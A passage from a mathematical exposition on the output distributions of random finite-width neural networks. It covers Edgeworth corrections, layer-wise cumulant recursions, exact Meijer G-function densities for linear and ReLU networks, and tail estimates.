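The antiderivative of He₄p₁ is −He₃p₁, with He₃(x) = x³ − 3x. On the positive half-line, He₄ changes sign at √(3 − √6) ≈ 0.742 and √(3 + √6) ≈ 2.334, where He₃p₁ equals −0.551 and 0.150. The absolute integrals over the three intervals separated by these points are 0.551, 0.700 and 0.150. Doubling their sum to include the negative half-line gives 2.80, so the distance is 0.875/n, or about 0.009 at n = 100. The Gaussian makes its largest error on the event that f lies within 0.742 of zero or more than 2.334 away from it, underestimating the probability by 0.875/n.

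The same calculation also gives the dependence between two outputs. To leading order, their joint density is the product of the two corrected densities times 1 + (5/(4n))(f₁² − 1)(f₂² − 1). At n = 100, the density at f₁ = f₂ = 2 is about 11% higher than it would be if the outputs were independent.

If the weights are skewed, the third cumulant adds a term κ₃He₃(x)/6. For the skewed output weights in the previous section, this term is about 0.56 He₃(x)/√n, which is larger than the He₄ term at large widths.

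### The terms of order 1/n²

Two terms of the characteristic function have order 1/n². One comes from the sixth cumulant, and the other from squaring the t⁴ term when the exponential is expanded. Together they add

(11/(12n²)) He₆(x) + (25/(128n²)) He₈(x)

inside the bracket. Integrating their combined absolute value in the same way shows that the density with only the He₄ term has an error of about 4.8/n². At n = 100 that is 0.0005, compared with 0.009 for the plain Gaussian.

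The average of cos f, which is φ(1), gives an exact check:

| Width | Exact | Gaussian | With the 1/n term | With the 1/n² terms too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72855 | 0.60653 | 0.79607 | 0.68669 |
| 10 | 0.64056 | 0.60653 | 0.64444 | 0.64006 |
| 100 | 0.61028 | 0.60653 | 0.61032 | 0.61028 |

### Merging hidden units in pairs

Antognini (2019), in *Finite size corrections for neural network Gaussian processes*, derived the one-layer correction with the renormalisation group, a method from physics. The method adds the contributions of the hidden units in pairs and divides each sum by √2. This keeps the variance the same and multiplies the cumulant of order k by 2^(1 − k/2). After log₂ n rounds, one variable remains. It has the distribution of the output, and its cumulant of order k is n^(1 − k/2) times that of a single unit. The Gaussian is the only finite-variance distribution that this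 operation leaves unchanged. Near it, the third-order deviation shrinks as n^(−1/2) and the fourth-order one as 1/n.

Antognini also drew 10⁸ networks with 128 ReLU units and uniformly distributed weights. The difference between their cumulative distribution and the Gaussian one followed He₃ times a Gaussian, as the theory predicts. The fitted constant was 9.405, which becomes 0.145 when the output variance is rescaled from 256/129² to 1. Uniform weights with variance 1 have a fourth moment of 9/5, which gives the hidden units a fourth moment of 18/5. The predicted coefficient is then also (9/5 × 18/5 − 3)/24 = 0.145, less than a quarter of the value for Gaussian weights.

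For widths between 8 and 148, the size of the correction fell as n^(−1.07), close to the predicted 1/n. The paper's final density formula has a minus sign in front of the He₄ term, which contradicts the general series just before it. For ReLU networks with these weights, the sign should be plus because the kurtosis is above 3.

### The fourth cumulant as a covariance

In a network with Gaussian output weights, the fourth cumulant measures how much the conditional variance S fluctuates. Given the last hidden layer, f is Gaussian with variance S, so E f⁴ = 3E[S²] and E f² = E[S]. Therefore

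κ₄ = 3E[S²] − 3(E[S])² = 3 Var S,

which is 15/n for the example network. For one output evaluated at four inputs a, b, c and d, the same argument gives

κ(f_a, f_b, f_c, f_d) = Cov(S_ab, S_cd) + Cov(S_ac, S_bd) + Cov(S_ad, S_bc),

where S_ab is the conditional covariance between the outputs at a and b. If the four values come from several outputs, only the pairings that match each output with itself contribute.

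Nica and Ortmann (October 2026) generalise this to every order in *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*. The cumulant of order 2p is a sum over all ways of dividing the 2p variables into pairs, and each pairing contributes the joint cumulant of order p of the corresponding entries of S. The example network's S has third cumulant 44/n², and six variables have 15 pairings, so κ₆ = 15 × 44/n² = 660/n². The short proof, which the AI model Claude found, uses the law of total cumulance. Given the hidden layer, the outputs are Gaussian, so every conditional cumulant except the covariance is zero, and only pairings contribute to the sum.

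With one hidden layer of width n, the output's 2p-th cumulant is of order n^(1−p). The units in a deep network are dependent, but *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (Hanin, 2023) proves that the dependence is weak enough to preserve this order at any fixed depth. The same estimate holds for derivatives of the network with respect to its input.

### How the cumulants pass from layer to layer

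Yaida (2019), in *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths*, gave the first recursions for the fourth cumulant in deep networks. They track three quantities through the layers: the limiting kernel, the fourth cumulant, and the 1/n correction to the covariance. For a single input, let S_ℓ be the conditional variance that hidden layer ℓ gives to the next layer. Then

Var S_ℓ = A/n + χ² Var S_(ℓ−1) + O(1/n²).

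Here A = C_W² Var[σ(z)²], where z is Gaussian with the limiting variance of layer ℓ. A measures the new randomness from averaging over only n units. The factor χ is the rate at which the next layer's limiting variance changes with this layer's, so the second term is the fluctuation carried over from earlier layers. The recursion starts from zero because the first layer's variance is fixed.

The ReLU networks with C_W = 2 have A = 5 and χ = 1, so each layer adds 5/n to the variance of S, and κ₄ is about 15L/n. The exact value is 3[(1 + 5/n)^L − 1], so the approximation requires L/n to be small. If χ stays below 1 and the kernel has settled to a constant value, the contribution from earlier layers decays and κ₄ levels off at 3A/(n(1 − χ²)).

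When the layers have different widths n_ℓ, the coefficient of He₄ for ReLU is (5/8) Σ_ℓ 1/n_ℓ. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan print 5/4 in place of 5/8, although their own moment formula gives 5/8. Because of this error, their ReLU correction is five times their linear one, when it should be 5/2 times. Using the printed value would double both the excess kurtosis and the estimated distance from the Gaussian.

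Yaida's derivation used the methods of theoretical physics and did not rigorously bound the errors. A book by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin extended the approach to derivatives of the network and to training, without needing cumulants beyond the fourth. Hanin then proved the single-input recursion and added recursions for the sixth and eighth cumulants. To leading order, each cumulant depends only on cumulants of the same or lower order in the layer below, so one can solve the recursions in order, starting with the lowest.

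With two hidden ReLU layers, the output's sixth cumulant is 15 times the third cumulant of S₂, which is 238/n² to leading order. Of this, 44/n² comes from the second layer's own randomness, 44/n² from the first layer's third cumulant, and 150/n² from the interaction between the variances of the two layers. The output's sixth cumulant is therefore 3,570/n² to leading order, more than five times its value with one hidden layer.

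For several inputs, the variance of S becomes a table C of covariances between its entries, multiplied by n. Yaida's recursion for this table has the same two parts as the single-input one. In matrix notation it reads

C_ℓ = F_ℓ + J_ℓ C_(ℓ−1) J_ℓᵀ,

where F_ℓ is the covariance of the products σ(z_a)σ(z_b) under the Gaussian limit, and J_ℓ contains the derivatives of the next kernel with respect to the current one. This is the standard rule for propagating small errors through a function. Nica and Ortmann prove the recursion for any finite set of inputs with a non-degenerate kernel, and write the derivatives as Gaussian averages of Hermite polynomials. An entry of the next kernel depends only on the current kernel at its own two inputs, so each update involves few terms, but the table grows quickly. For 100 inputs it has about 12.8 million distinct entries.

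For two orthogonal inputs x and x′ to a linear network, a first-order recursion gives zero covariance between f₁(x)² and f₂(x′)² at every depth. Nica and Ortmann solve the linear case exactly and find that this covariance is zero with one hidden layer but positive with more. At width 32 and depth 8, it is about 0.06. The first-order recursion omits this covariance because it is of order 1/n².

### Two theorems on the error

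Two papers from 2026 use these expansions to bound the total variation distance. Both assume Gaussian weights, an activation function with at most polynomial growth, and an invertible kernel on the chosen inputs.

In May, Celli (2026), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Edgeworth Expansions for Multivariate Neural Network Outputs*, proved an error of order n^(−m) for every positive integer m. The expansion uses Hermite polynomials up to degree 4m − 2. For one output at one input with limiting variance 1, it is

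p₁(x) [1 + Σ_k E[(S − 1)^k] He_2k(x)/(2^k k!)],

with k running from 1 to 2m − 1. The formula carries the Taylor expansion of E p_S from the previous section to higher order. For the example network, the k = 1 term vanishes because S has mean 1, and the k = 2 term is the familiar (5/(8n))He₄. Setting m = 1 therefore gives the plain Gaussian and its 1/n error. Setting m = 2 adds He₄ and He₆, and reduces the error to order 1/n².

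When the mean of the conditional covariance equals the limiting kernel, Celli also proved a matching lower bound of order n^(−m), so the rate for this expansion cannot be improved. The upper bound extends to non-Gaussian weights in the earlier layers if the output weights and all biases are Gaussian, the activation function has bounded slope, and all moments of the weights are finite.

In October, Nica and Ortmann independently proved that the correction with the He₄ term alone has an error of order 1/n². The He₆ term is of order 1/n², so that rate does not require it. Their proof uses a similar Taylor expansion, in which the second-order term gives exactly the fourth-cumulant correction and the third-order term is of order 1/n².

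Celli expands around the Gaussian with the infinite-width kernel K as its covariance, while Nica and Ortmann use the finite network's mean covariance, which differs from K by about σ/n for some matrix σ. This difference adds a second-degree Hermite term of order 1/n to Celli's expansion, because the derivative of a Gaussian density with respect to its variance is ½He₂ times the density. Nica and Ortmann's expansion doesn't have this term, so its only correction of order 1/n is the fourth-cumulant term.

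The two centres coincide for a ReLU network at one input but generally differ for a deep ReLU network at several inputs. The standard kernel recursion gives K, but the coefficients of Celli's expansion are moments of S that have no explicit formula in general. Nica and Ortmann's recursions give both the mean covariance and the fourth cumulants to the accuracy their theorem needs.

### Corrected priors and posteriors

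The corrected density is easiest to use as a Bayesian prior when the correction is written in derivative form, as *Bayesian inference with finitely wide neural networks* (Lu, 2023) showed. The prior on the outputs is a Gaussian density plus a sum of its fourth derivatives, each multiplied by the corresponding fourth cumulant and divided by 24. Integrating out one output removes every term that contains a derivative with respect to that output and leaves the corrected density of the others. The prior is therefore consistent between any set of inputs and its subsets. Yaida's version instead puts a quartic polynomial in the exponent, and its marginals don't have the same simple form.

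Adding Gaussian observation noise only adds the noise variance to the covariance, so predictions remain explicit. Suppose the example network's output is observed as y with noise of variance s², and let α = (1 + s²)^(−1/2). To leading order the posterior mean is

α²y + (5/(2n)) s² α⁵ He₃(αy).

With s² = 1 and n = 100, an observation of 4 gives a posterior mean of about 2.06 instead of the Gaussian value 2, and an observation of 1 gives 0.492 instead of 0.5. The corrected prior assigns more probability to large outputs, so it shrinks a large observation less. Lu's worked example, a network of cosine units, has a minus sign in front of this correction, but it should be a plus because the prior has positive excess kurtosis.

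Celli proved that if the likelihood is bounded and continuous, replacing the network prior with the expansion changes the posterior by at most a constant times n^(−m) in total variation, the same order as the error in the prior. For fixed data, the He₄ and He₆ terms therefore reduce the posterior error from order 1/n to 1/n². As with the Gaussian prior, the constant can be very large when there are many observations.

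*Predicting the Outputs of Finite Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Gradients* (Naveh, Ben David and colleagues, 2021) applied the leading correction to trained networks. Gradient descent with added noise and weight decay samples approximately from a Bayesian posterior, so the corrected prior predicts the average output during training. These predictions were significantly more accurate than the Gaussian process's. The correction was negligible for very small and for large training sets.

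### Where the expansion fails

The corrected density can be negative, so it need not be a probability density. He₄ reaches its minimum of −6 at x = ±√3, so the bracket 1 + κ₄He₄/24 is negative there when κ₄ exceeds 4. For the example network, this happens at widths 1, 2 and 3. At width 3, the corrected density at √3 is −0.022, while the true density is 0.054 and the Gaussian density is 0.089. At width 100, the corrected density first becomes negative at 18 hidden layers. Both 2026 theorems therefore treat the expansion as a signed measure, which can assign negative values to some events.

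If κ₄ is negative, the corrected density is negative far from zero at every width. For example, if the hidden units output ±1 and the output weights are uniformly distributed, then κ₄ = −1.2/n. With 20 units, the corrected density is negative beyond about ±4.8, although the network can produce outputs up to 7.7.

Higher-order terms can also make the approximation worse at small widths, because high-degree Hermite polynomials oscillate with large amplitude. At n = 5, the example network's density at x = 1 is 0.167. The Gaussian gives 0.242 and the He₄ correction improves this to 0.181, but adding the 1/n² terms gives 0.074. At n = 100, those terms change the density at x = 1 by about 0.1%.

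Celli reports the same kind of deterioration and attributes it to He₈, but the printed coefficient of He₈ makes it look much worse than it is. The coefficient should be E[(S − 1)⁴]/384. The example network's S is an average of n independent terms with variance 5 and fourth central moment 633, so E[(S − 1)⁴] = 75/n² + 558/n³. The correct coefficient is

25/(128n²) + 93/(64n³),

whereas the printed one tends to 25/(64n), which is a full power of n too large. At width 20 the printed value is 0.039 and the correct one is 0.0007. Since He₈(0) = 105, the printed term adds 4.1 to the bracket at zero, compared with 0.07 for the correct one. The same worked example also labels the He₄ density as m = 1, although the general definition includes He₄ only from m = 2.

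Even with correct coefficients, the series diverges at every fixed width. The moments of S grow factorially because S has an exponential tail, and at x = 0 the terms eventually grow about as fast as k!(4/n)^k. Adding terms therefore improves the approximation only up to a number of terms that depends on the width. The theorems guarantee only that a fixed number of terms becomes more accurate as n grows.

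An Edgeworth expansion truncated after any finite number of terms is a polynomial times a Gaussian, so it decays faster than the exponential tails of the true density, as Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan showed.

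## Computing the exact finite-width distribution with Fourier, Hankel and Mellin transforms

For some networks, one can compute the output distribution exactly instead of approximating it with a corrected Gaussian. The known formulas cover networks with Gaussian weights, no biases and linear or ReLU units, evaluated at a single input. They hold at every width and depth, even for networks far too narrow for an Edgeworth expansion to be accurate.

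### Why one input and no biases make the problem solvable

Given the last hidden layer, the m outputs at one input are independent Gaussians with the same variance S. Their joint density therefore depends only on the length r of the output vector, and averaging over S preserves this symmetry. The joint characteristic function φ likewise depends only on the length t of its argument, so the m-dimensional inverse Fourier transform reduces to a single integral:

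p(r) = (2π)^(−m/2) r^(1−m/2) ∫₀^∞ t^(m/2) J_(m/2−1)(rt) φ(t) dt.

Up to powers of r and t, this is a Hankel transform. J is the Bessel function of the first kind, which appears when averaging a complex exponential over all directions. For a single output, J is a cosine up to a simple factor, and the formula becomes p(x) = (1/π) ∫₀^∞ cos(xt) φ(t) dt.

The hidden layers have the same symmetry, so each layer affects the next only through its length. In the example network, the output is a standard Gaussian N times √S. With L hidden layers it is

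f = N √(R₁R₂⋯R_L),

where all the factors are independent. For ReLU units, each R_ℓ is the average of n independent copies of 2 max(z, 0)², with z a standard Gaussian. For linear units it is the average of n copies of z². The output is therefore a product of independent random variables.

The product form fails when the network has biases, because each layer then adds C_b to the variance before the next layer multiplies it. For ReLU networks, it also fails with a second input, because how the lengths of the two hidden vectors change in the next layer depends on the angle between them.

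### The Mellin transform and the Meijer G-function

The Mellin transform of a function g on the positive numbers is

M(s) = ∫₀^∞ x^(s−1) g(x) dx.

The Mellin transform of the density g of a positive random variable X is M(s) = E X^(s−1). If X and Y are independent, E (XY)^(s−1) is the product of E X^(s−1) and E Y^(s−1), so the Mellin transforms of their densities multiply when the variables are multiplied, just as characteristic functions multiply when independent variables are added. Integrating x^(−s) M(s)/(2πi) along a vertical line in the complex plane recovers g(x).

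Squares of Gaussians have simple Mellin transforms. A sum of n squared standard Gaussians equals 2T, where T has a Gamma distribution with shape a = n/2 and density T^(a−1) e^(−T)/Γ(a). The Mellin transform of this density is E T^(s−1) = Γ(a + s − 1)/Γ(a). The square of a linear network's output is a constant times a product of such variables, so the Mellin transform of its density is a product of Gamma functions.

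The Meijer G-function is the inverse transform of such a product. The case needed for densities is

G(x | b₁, …, b_q) = (1/2πi) ∫ x^(−s) Γ(b₁ + s) ⋯ Γ(b_q + s) ds,

with the vertical line to the right of all the poles of the Gamma functions. The general definition also allows Gamma functions of −s and Gamma functions in the denominator.

The G-function with a single parameter equal to 0 is an exponential. The poles of Γ(s) are at 0, −1, −2, …, and the residue at −k is (−1)^k/k!. Moving the integration line left past all of them gives Σ_k (−x)^k/k! = e^(−x).

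With two parameters, 0 and ν, it is

G(x | 0, ν) = ∫₀^∞ T^(ν−1) exp(−T − x/T) dT = 2x^(ν/2) K_ν(2√x),

where K_ν is the modified Bessel function of the second kind. To check the first equality, take the Mellin transform of the integral in x. The factor exp(−x/T) gives T^s Γ(s), and the remaining integral over T gives Γ(ν + s), so the product is Γ(s)Γ(ν + s), as the definition requires. The second equality is a standard integral formula for K_ν.

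### The density for one hidden layer of linear units

Given the hidden layer, the output of a linear network is Gaussian with variance S = 2T/n, where T has shape n/2. Averaging the Gaussian density over T gives

p(x) = √(n/(4π)) / Γ(n/2) · ∫₀^∞ T^((n−1)/2 − 1) exp(−T − nx²/(4T)) dT.

The integral is G(nx²/4 | 0, (n−1)/2), so

p(x) = √(n/π) / Γ(n/2) · (√n |x|/2)^((n−1)/2) K_((n−1)/2)(√n |x|).

Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan obtain the same density as the Hankel transform of the characteristic function (1 + t²/n)^(−n/2). With one hidden unit, the density is K₀(|x|)/π, which is the density of a product of two Gaussians and is infinite at zero. With two units it is the Laplace density, and with four it is (|x| + ½) exp(−2|x|). At every even width, the density is a polynomial in |x| times exp(−√n |x|).

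### Deeper linear networks

For L hidden layers of width n and one output, the density is

p(x) = √(n^L/(2^(L+1) π)) · Γ(n/2)^(−L) · G(n^L x²/2^(L+1) | 0, (n−1)/2, …, (n−1)/2),

with (n−1)/2 repeated L times. The first parameter comes from the Gaussian output weights, and each hidden layer contributes one of the others.

Noci and colleagues prove the formula by induction on depth. Suppose that the density of the last hidden layer, at a vector of length r, is proportional to G(cr² | b₁, …, b_L) for some constant c. Given r, the output is Gaussian with variance r²/n. The output density is therefore proportional to

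∫₀^∞ r^(n−2) exp(−nx²/(2r²)) G(cr² | b₁, …, b_L) dr,

where r^(n−1) comes from the volume of a thin spherical shell and 1/r from the normalisation of the Gaussian.

We next write the exponential as an inverse Mellin integral, exp(−u) = (1/2πi) ∫ u^(−s) Γ(s) ds. With u = nx²/(2r²), the factor u^(−s) splits into a power of x and a power of r. The integral over r is then a Mellin transform of a G-function, so it equals a product of the Gamma functions Γ(b_j + (n−1)/2 + s). The remaining integral over s contains this product and Γ(s), so it is a G-function with parameters 0 and b_j + (n−1)/2.

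If the next layer has n units instead of one output, the Gaussian normalisation is r^(−n) and the parameters do not shift. The first layer's density is proportional to G(r²/2 | 0) = exp(−r²/2), so the density at hidden layer L has L parameters, all equal to 0. The step to a single output shifts all L of them to (n−1)/2.

Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan instead alternate between characteristic functions and densities. They use a Laplace transform to add a layer and a Hankel transform to return to the density. Both transforms turn G-functions into G-functions. For linear networks, the density also follows from older results on products of Gaussian random matrices, as both papers acknowledge.

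With m outputs and hidden widths n₁, …, n_L, the parameters are 0 and (n_ℓ − m)/2, so the shape of the joint density depends only on the differences n_ℓ − m, apart from a rescaling of its argument.

The formula gives the height of the density at zero directly. There, G equals the product of Γ(b_j) over its nonzero parameters, so for n ≥ 2

p(0) = (2π)^(−1/2) [√(n/2) Γ((n−1)/2)/Γ(n/2)]^L.

At n = 10 the bracket is 1.084. The height is 0.432 with one hidden layer, 0.508 with three and 0.891 with ten. The Gaussian limit has height 0.399 at every depth. Noci and colleagues also give the distribution function as a G-function. Integrating a density from x to infinity changes its Mellin transform from M(s) to M(s + 1)/s. Since 1/s equals Γ(s)/Γ(s + 1), the new transform is still a ratio of Gamma functions.

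### ReLU networks as mixtures of linear networks

The binomial expansion of the example network's characteristic function is a sum over the number k of active units, and one can invert it term by term. The k = 0 term is the constant 2^(−n), whose inverse Fourier transform is a point mass at zero. Each other term is a multiple of (1 + 2t²/n)^(−k/2) and gives a Bessel density, so

p(x) = 2^(−n) δ(x) + Σ_(k≥1) C(n, k) 2^(−n) p_k(x),

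p_k(x) = √(n/(2π)) / Γ(k/2) · (√(n/8) |x|)^((k−1)/2) K_((k−1)/2)(√(n/2) |x|),

where δ(x) denotes a unit of probability concentrated at zero. With two hidden units this is

p(x) = ¼ δ(x) + K₀(|x|)/(2π) + ⅛ exp(−|x|).

Even without the point mass, the density is infinite at zero for every width, because K₀ is infinite there. This singularity comes only from networks with exactly one active unit, which occur with probability n2^(−n). That probability is about 0.01 at n = 10 and about 10^(−28) at n = 100, so no simulation of a wide network would detect the singularity.

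The mixture extends to deeper networks because the sign of a centred Gaussian is independent of its magnitude. Given the previous layer, each unit is active with probability ½, independently of the other units and of the magnitudes of the active ones. The output density is therefore a binomially weighted mixture of the densities of deep linear networks whose widths k₁, …, k_L are the numbers of active units in each layer. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan prove this by splitting the integral over a hidden layer according to which units are positive. The integrand is even in every coordinate, so each integral over a half-line is half the integral over the whole line, and the inactive coordinates then integrate out.

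The output is zero if all the units in any one layer are inactive, so the point mass at zero is 1 − Π_ℓ (1 − 2^(−n_ℓ)). For three hidden layers, it is about 0.003 when the width is 10 and 0.58 when the width is 2.

### Even moments and the kurtosis

The product form gives every even moment without any special functions. Since N and the R_ℓ are independent,

E f^(2k) = (2k − 1)!! (E R^k)^L,

where (2k − 1)!! = 1·3·5⋯(2k − 1) is the 2k-th moment of a standard Gaussian. For linear units, nR is a sum of n squared Gaussians, and E R^k = n(n + 2)⋯(n + 2k − 2)/n^k. For ReLU units, one replaces n in the numerator by the number of active units, multiplies by 2^k, and averages over the binomial distribution. All odd moments are zero by symmetry.

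| Moment | Gaussian | Linear network | ReLU network | ReLU, n = 10, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E f² | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E f⁴ | 3 | 3(1 + 2/n)^L | 3(1 + 5/n)^L | 10.1 |
| E f⁶ | 15 | 15(1 + 6/n + 8/n²)^L | 15(1 + 15/n + 44/n²)^L | 381 |
| E f⁸ | 105 | 105(1 + 12/n + 44/n² + 48/n³)^L | 105(1 + 30/n + 251/n² + 558/n³)^L | 37,075 |

Because the variance is 1, the fourth moment is the kurtosis. For ReLU networks it is 3(1 + 5/n)^L. Noci and colleagues write the exponent as L − 1 because their L is the number of weight matrices. Keeping only the leading correction, as in the previous section, gives 3 + 15L/n, which is 7.5 instead of 10.1 for the network in the last column. *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks* uses the fourth cumulant, which is the exact kurtosis minus 3, in its He₄ term. At width 100, with two, four and eight hidden layers, the resulting density matches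 histograms of 2²⁴ simulated outputs more closely than the plain Gaussian does.

Exact moments also help in choosing a prior. If every weight has variance 1, rather than one that shrinks with the width, Noci and colleagues' formula gives an output variance of (n/2)^L for an input of unit length and L hidden layers of width n. With three hidden layers of width 100, that is 125,000. They suggest fixing the output variance first and then distributing it over the layers. Depth and width then set the kurtosis separately from the variance.

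### Numerical checks, cost and bottlenecks

Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan compared their exact densities with estimates from 10⁸ random networks, for one to three hidden layers and widths from 1 to 100. The two agree for both linear and ReLU networks.

The ReLU formula is slow to evaluate because it contains n^L G-functions. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2021, *Supplemental Material*) dropped all terms with binomial weights below 2^(−52). At width 100, this left 77 terms for one hidden layer, 4,537 for two and 208,243 for three, and the computations took 24 seconds, 3.5 hours and 153 hours, respectively.

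Taking the Mellin transform before summing avoids most of this computation. Because the R_ℓ are independent, the transform of the continuous part of the density is a factor for N multiplied by the L-th power of a single sum of n terms. For three layers of width 100, one numerical inversion then replaces the million G-functions.

They also computed the density for a bottleneck, a linear network with hidden widths 100, n₂ and 100. They found that a narrow middle layer makes the distribution look more like that of a uniformly narrow network than that of a wide one. The kurtosis gives a more precise comparison. It is 3 × 1.02² × 2 = 6.2 at n₂ = 2, compared with 3.2 when all three layers have width 100 and 24 when all have width 2. The bottleneck's kurtosis is close to the value of 6 for a network with a single hidden layer of width 2, because the factors R from its two wide layers are both close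 to 1.

### The ReLU prior as a scale mixture of normals

Coulson and Wells (2026), in *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks*, rewrite the ReLU density without G-functions. Given the number k_ℓ of active units in each layer ℓ and a shared variance V, the p outputs are independent Gaussians. The variance V is a constant times a product of Gamma variables with shapes k_ℓ/2. They leave out the point mass at zero.

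They use this form to study the classical problem of estimating a vector θ of p unknown numbers from Y = θ + noise, where the noise is standard Gaussian. Using Y as the estimate gives an expected squared error of p for every θ, and no estimator has a smaller worst-case error. Any estimator whose expected squared error never exceeds p is therefore minimax.

Suppose the prior for θ is the distribution of the p outputs of a random ReLU network at a fixed input. Given V, the posterior mean is Y·V/(1 + V), so the Bayes estimate shrinks Y towards zero by the fraction E[1/(1 + V) | Y]. Coulson and Wells prove that when p ≥ 3, this estimate is not minimax for any fixed weight variances, because the prior's tails are too thin and the estimate shrinks large observations too much. When |Y|² = u is large, the fraction is at least of order u^(−L/(L+1)), so u times the fraction grows without limit, and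 the error is too large once this product exceeds 2p. Extra depth slows the growth, but extra width changes only the constants.

For p ≥ 5, they repair the estimator by making the scale of the weights random, so that V has density proportional to (1 + v)^(−(p/2−1)). The estimator is then minimax. It is also admissible, meaning that no other estimator is at least as good for every θ and better for some. But V now has the same distribution for every width and depth, so the prior on θ no longer depends on the network. The guarantee therefore gives no reason to prefer one architecture to another. It comes from the chosen distribution of V, which is closely related to a prior that Strawderman proposed for the same problem in 1971.

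### Where the exact solution stops

The product form requires Gaussian weights, because with other weights the next layer's distribution depends on the direction of the hidden vector as well as its length. It also requires σ(cz) = cσ(z) for every c > 0, which excludes tanh. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero, satisfies this condition. But its R is a sum of Gamma variables with two different scales, so the binomial mixture of G-functions does not apply.

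For linear networks, the exact result extends to any number of inputs. A linear network with one output computes f(x) = w·x, where the random vector w has a rotationally symmetric distribution. Its outputs at any list of inputs are therefore √(R₁⋯R_L) times a Gaussian vector with covariances x_a·x_b. *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks with multiple outputs* (Bassetti, Gherardi and colleagues, 2024) extends this to D outputs, if every hidden layer has more than D units. Each R_ℓ becomes a D × D Wishart matrix, the average of n_ℓ outer products of standard Gaussian vectors with themselves. The widths are only parameters of the distributions of these matrices, so the dimension of the integral does not grow with the width. With Gaussian observation noise, the posterior is also an explicit mixture of Gaussians. For linear convolutional networks, the matrices have one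 row and one column per input position.

This argument fails for ReLU networks because different inputs activate different sets of units. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan's method relies on rotational symmetry, and they leave open how to extend it to several inputs or to networks with biases.

The G-function formula also makes the Gaussian limit hard to see. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan wanted to expand the characteristic function for large n and apply Lévy's theorem, but they knew of no suitable expansion of the G-function when its parameters and argument change together with n, so they used an Edgeworth series instead. The product form gives the limit directly, since each R_ℓ tends to 1 by the law of large numbers. Noci and colleagues use the moments to show that, at fixed depth, (E R^k)^L tends to 1 for every k. Since a Gaussian is determined by its moments, the output converges in distribution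 regardless of the order in which the widths grow. The same moments have a different limit when depth grows in proportion to width, which a later section covers.

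## Estimating the probability of rare outputs

A small total variation error does not guarantee a small relative error in the probability of a rare event. At width 100, the example network's output exceeds 5 with probability about 2.4 in a million, and the Gaussian limit underestimates this by a factor of 8. The error bounds for Edgeworth expansions have the same weakness, because the probability of an output above √n shrinks exponentially in n, faster than any n^(−m).

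For linear and ReLU networks at a single input, the exact output densities give tail probabilities directly. Large deviation theory covers other activation functions and several inputs. It gives the exponent of a rare event's probability, but not the factor multiplying the exponential.

### Tails at a fixed width

The example network's tail decays roughly like exp(−√(n/2)|x|), while the tail of its Gaussian limit decays like exp(−x²/2). Depth makes the network's tail heavier. A variable X is sub-Weibull with parameter θ if P(|X| ≥ x) ≤ a exp(−(x/c)^(1/θ)) for some constants a and c. Gaussian tails have θ = 1/2, exponential tails have θ = 1, and a larger θ allows heavier tails.

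*Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level* (Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues, 2019) proves that with Gaussian weights the units in layer ℓ are sub-Weibull with parameter ℓ/2, and that no smaller parameter works. An output of a network with d weight matrices behaves like a pre-activation in layer d, so its parameter is d/2. The result requires an activation function that grows linearly in at least one direction and no faster than linearly in either, such as ReLU. The layer widths affect the constants in the tail bound but not the parameter.

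For ReLU networks without biases, the exact moment of order 2k, (2k − 1)!! (E R^k)^L, gives the same result. For large k, each of the L + 1 factors grows like k^k, up to a constant to the power k. The 2k-th root of the moment therefore grows like k^((L+1)/2), which characterises a sub-Weibull variable with parameter (L + 1)/2. The product form also gives the constant. As x grows at fixed width,

log P(|f| > x) ≈ −((L + 1)/2) (n/2)^(L/(L+1)) x^(2/(L+1)).

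A very large output most likely occurs when every unit is active and the increase is spread evenly over the L + 1 independent factors. For L = 1, the formula gives −√(n/2) x, as above.

Bounded activation functions such as tanh keep the conditional variance below C_b + C_W, so the output has Gaussian-like tails at any depth. But this maximum variance, rather than the smaller limiting variance K, sets the decay rate far out, so the Gaussian limit still underestimates the tail. Vladimirova and colleagues also state that batch and layer normalisation leave the tail parameter unchanged. This cannot be right in general, because both methods divide values by their own standard deviation, taken over a batch of inputs or over a layer. This bounds the normalised values, so the next layer's pre-activations have Gaussian-like tails.

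The Gaussian limit and every finite Edgeworth expansion have parameter 1/2 at every depth. So for an unbounded activation function like ReLU, the ratio of the approximate tail probability to the true one tends to zero as x grows.

### Cramér's theorem for the example network

The example network's tail changes from Gaussian to exponential at outputs of order √n, so it is useful to know how fast P(f > a√n) shrinks as n grows.

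The main tool is the Laplace transform E exp(tX), also called the moment generating function. It is the characteristic function with a real exponent in place of an imaginary one, so large values of X dominate it. The scaled output f/√n is the average of n independent copies of Y = v√2 max(z, 0), and the same two integrals as before give

Λ(t) = log E exp(tY) = log[1/2 + (1/2)(1 − 2t²)^(−1/2)], for |t| < 1/√2.

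If f ≥ a√n, the sum of the Y_j is at least na, so exp(t Σ_j Y_j) is at least exp(nta) for any t > 0. By Markov's inequality,

P(f ≥ a√n) ≤ exp(−n(ta − Λ(t))).

The best choice of t gives the exponent I(a) = sup_t (ta − Λ(t)), the Legendre transform of Λ. Cramér's theorem shows that this exponent cannot be improved, because (1/n) log P(f ≥ a√n) tends to −I(a). The theorem requires only that the Laplace transform be finite near t = 0. To prove the lower bound, one reweights the distribution of Y by exp(tY), with t chosen so that the new mean is a. An average near a is then typical, and undoing the reweighting multiplies its probability by roughly exp(−nI(a)).

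To compute I(a), write u = (1 − 2t²)^(−1/2). Setting the derivative of ta − Λ(t) to zero gives

2u⁴(u − 1) = a²(u + 1).

For a = 1, the solution is u ≈ 1.352, so t ≈ 0.476 and Λ(t) ≈ 0.162. The rate is I(1) ≈ 0.314, whereas the Gaussian rate is a²/2 = 0.5. At n = 100, the exponents are −31.4 and −50, so the Gaussian limit underestimates the probability of an output above 10 by a factor of about e^18.

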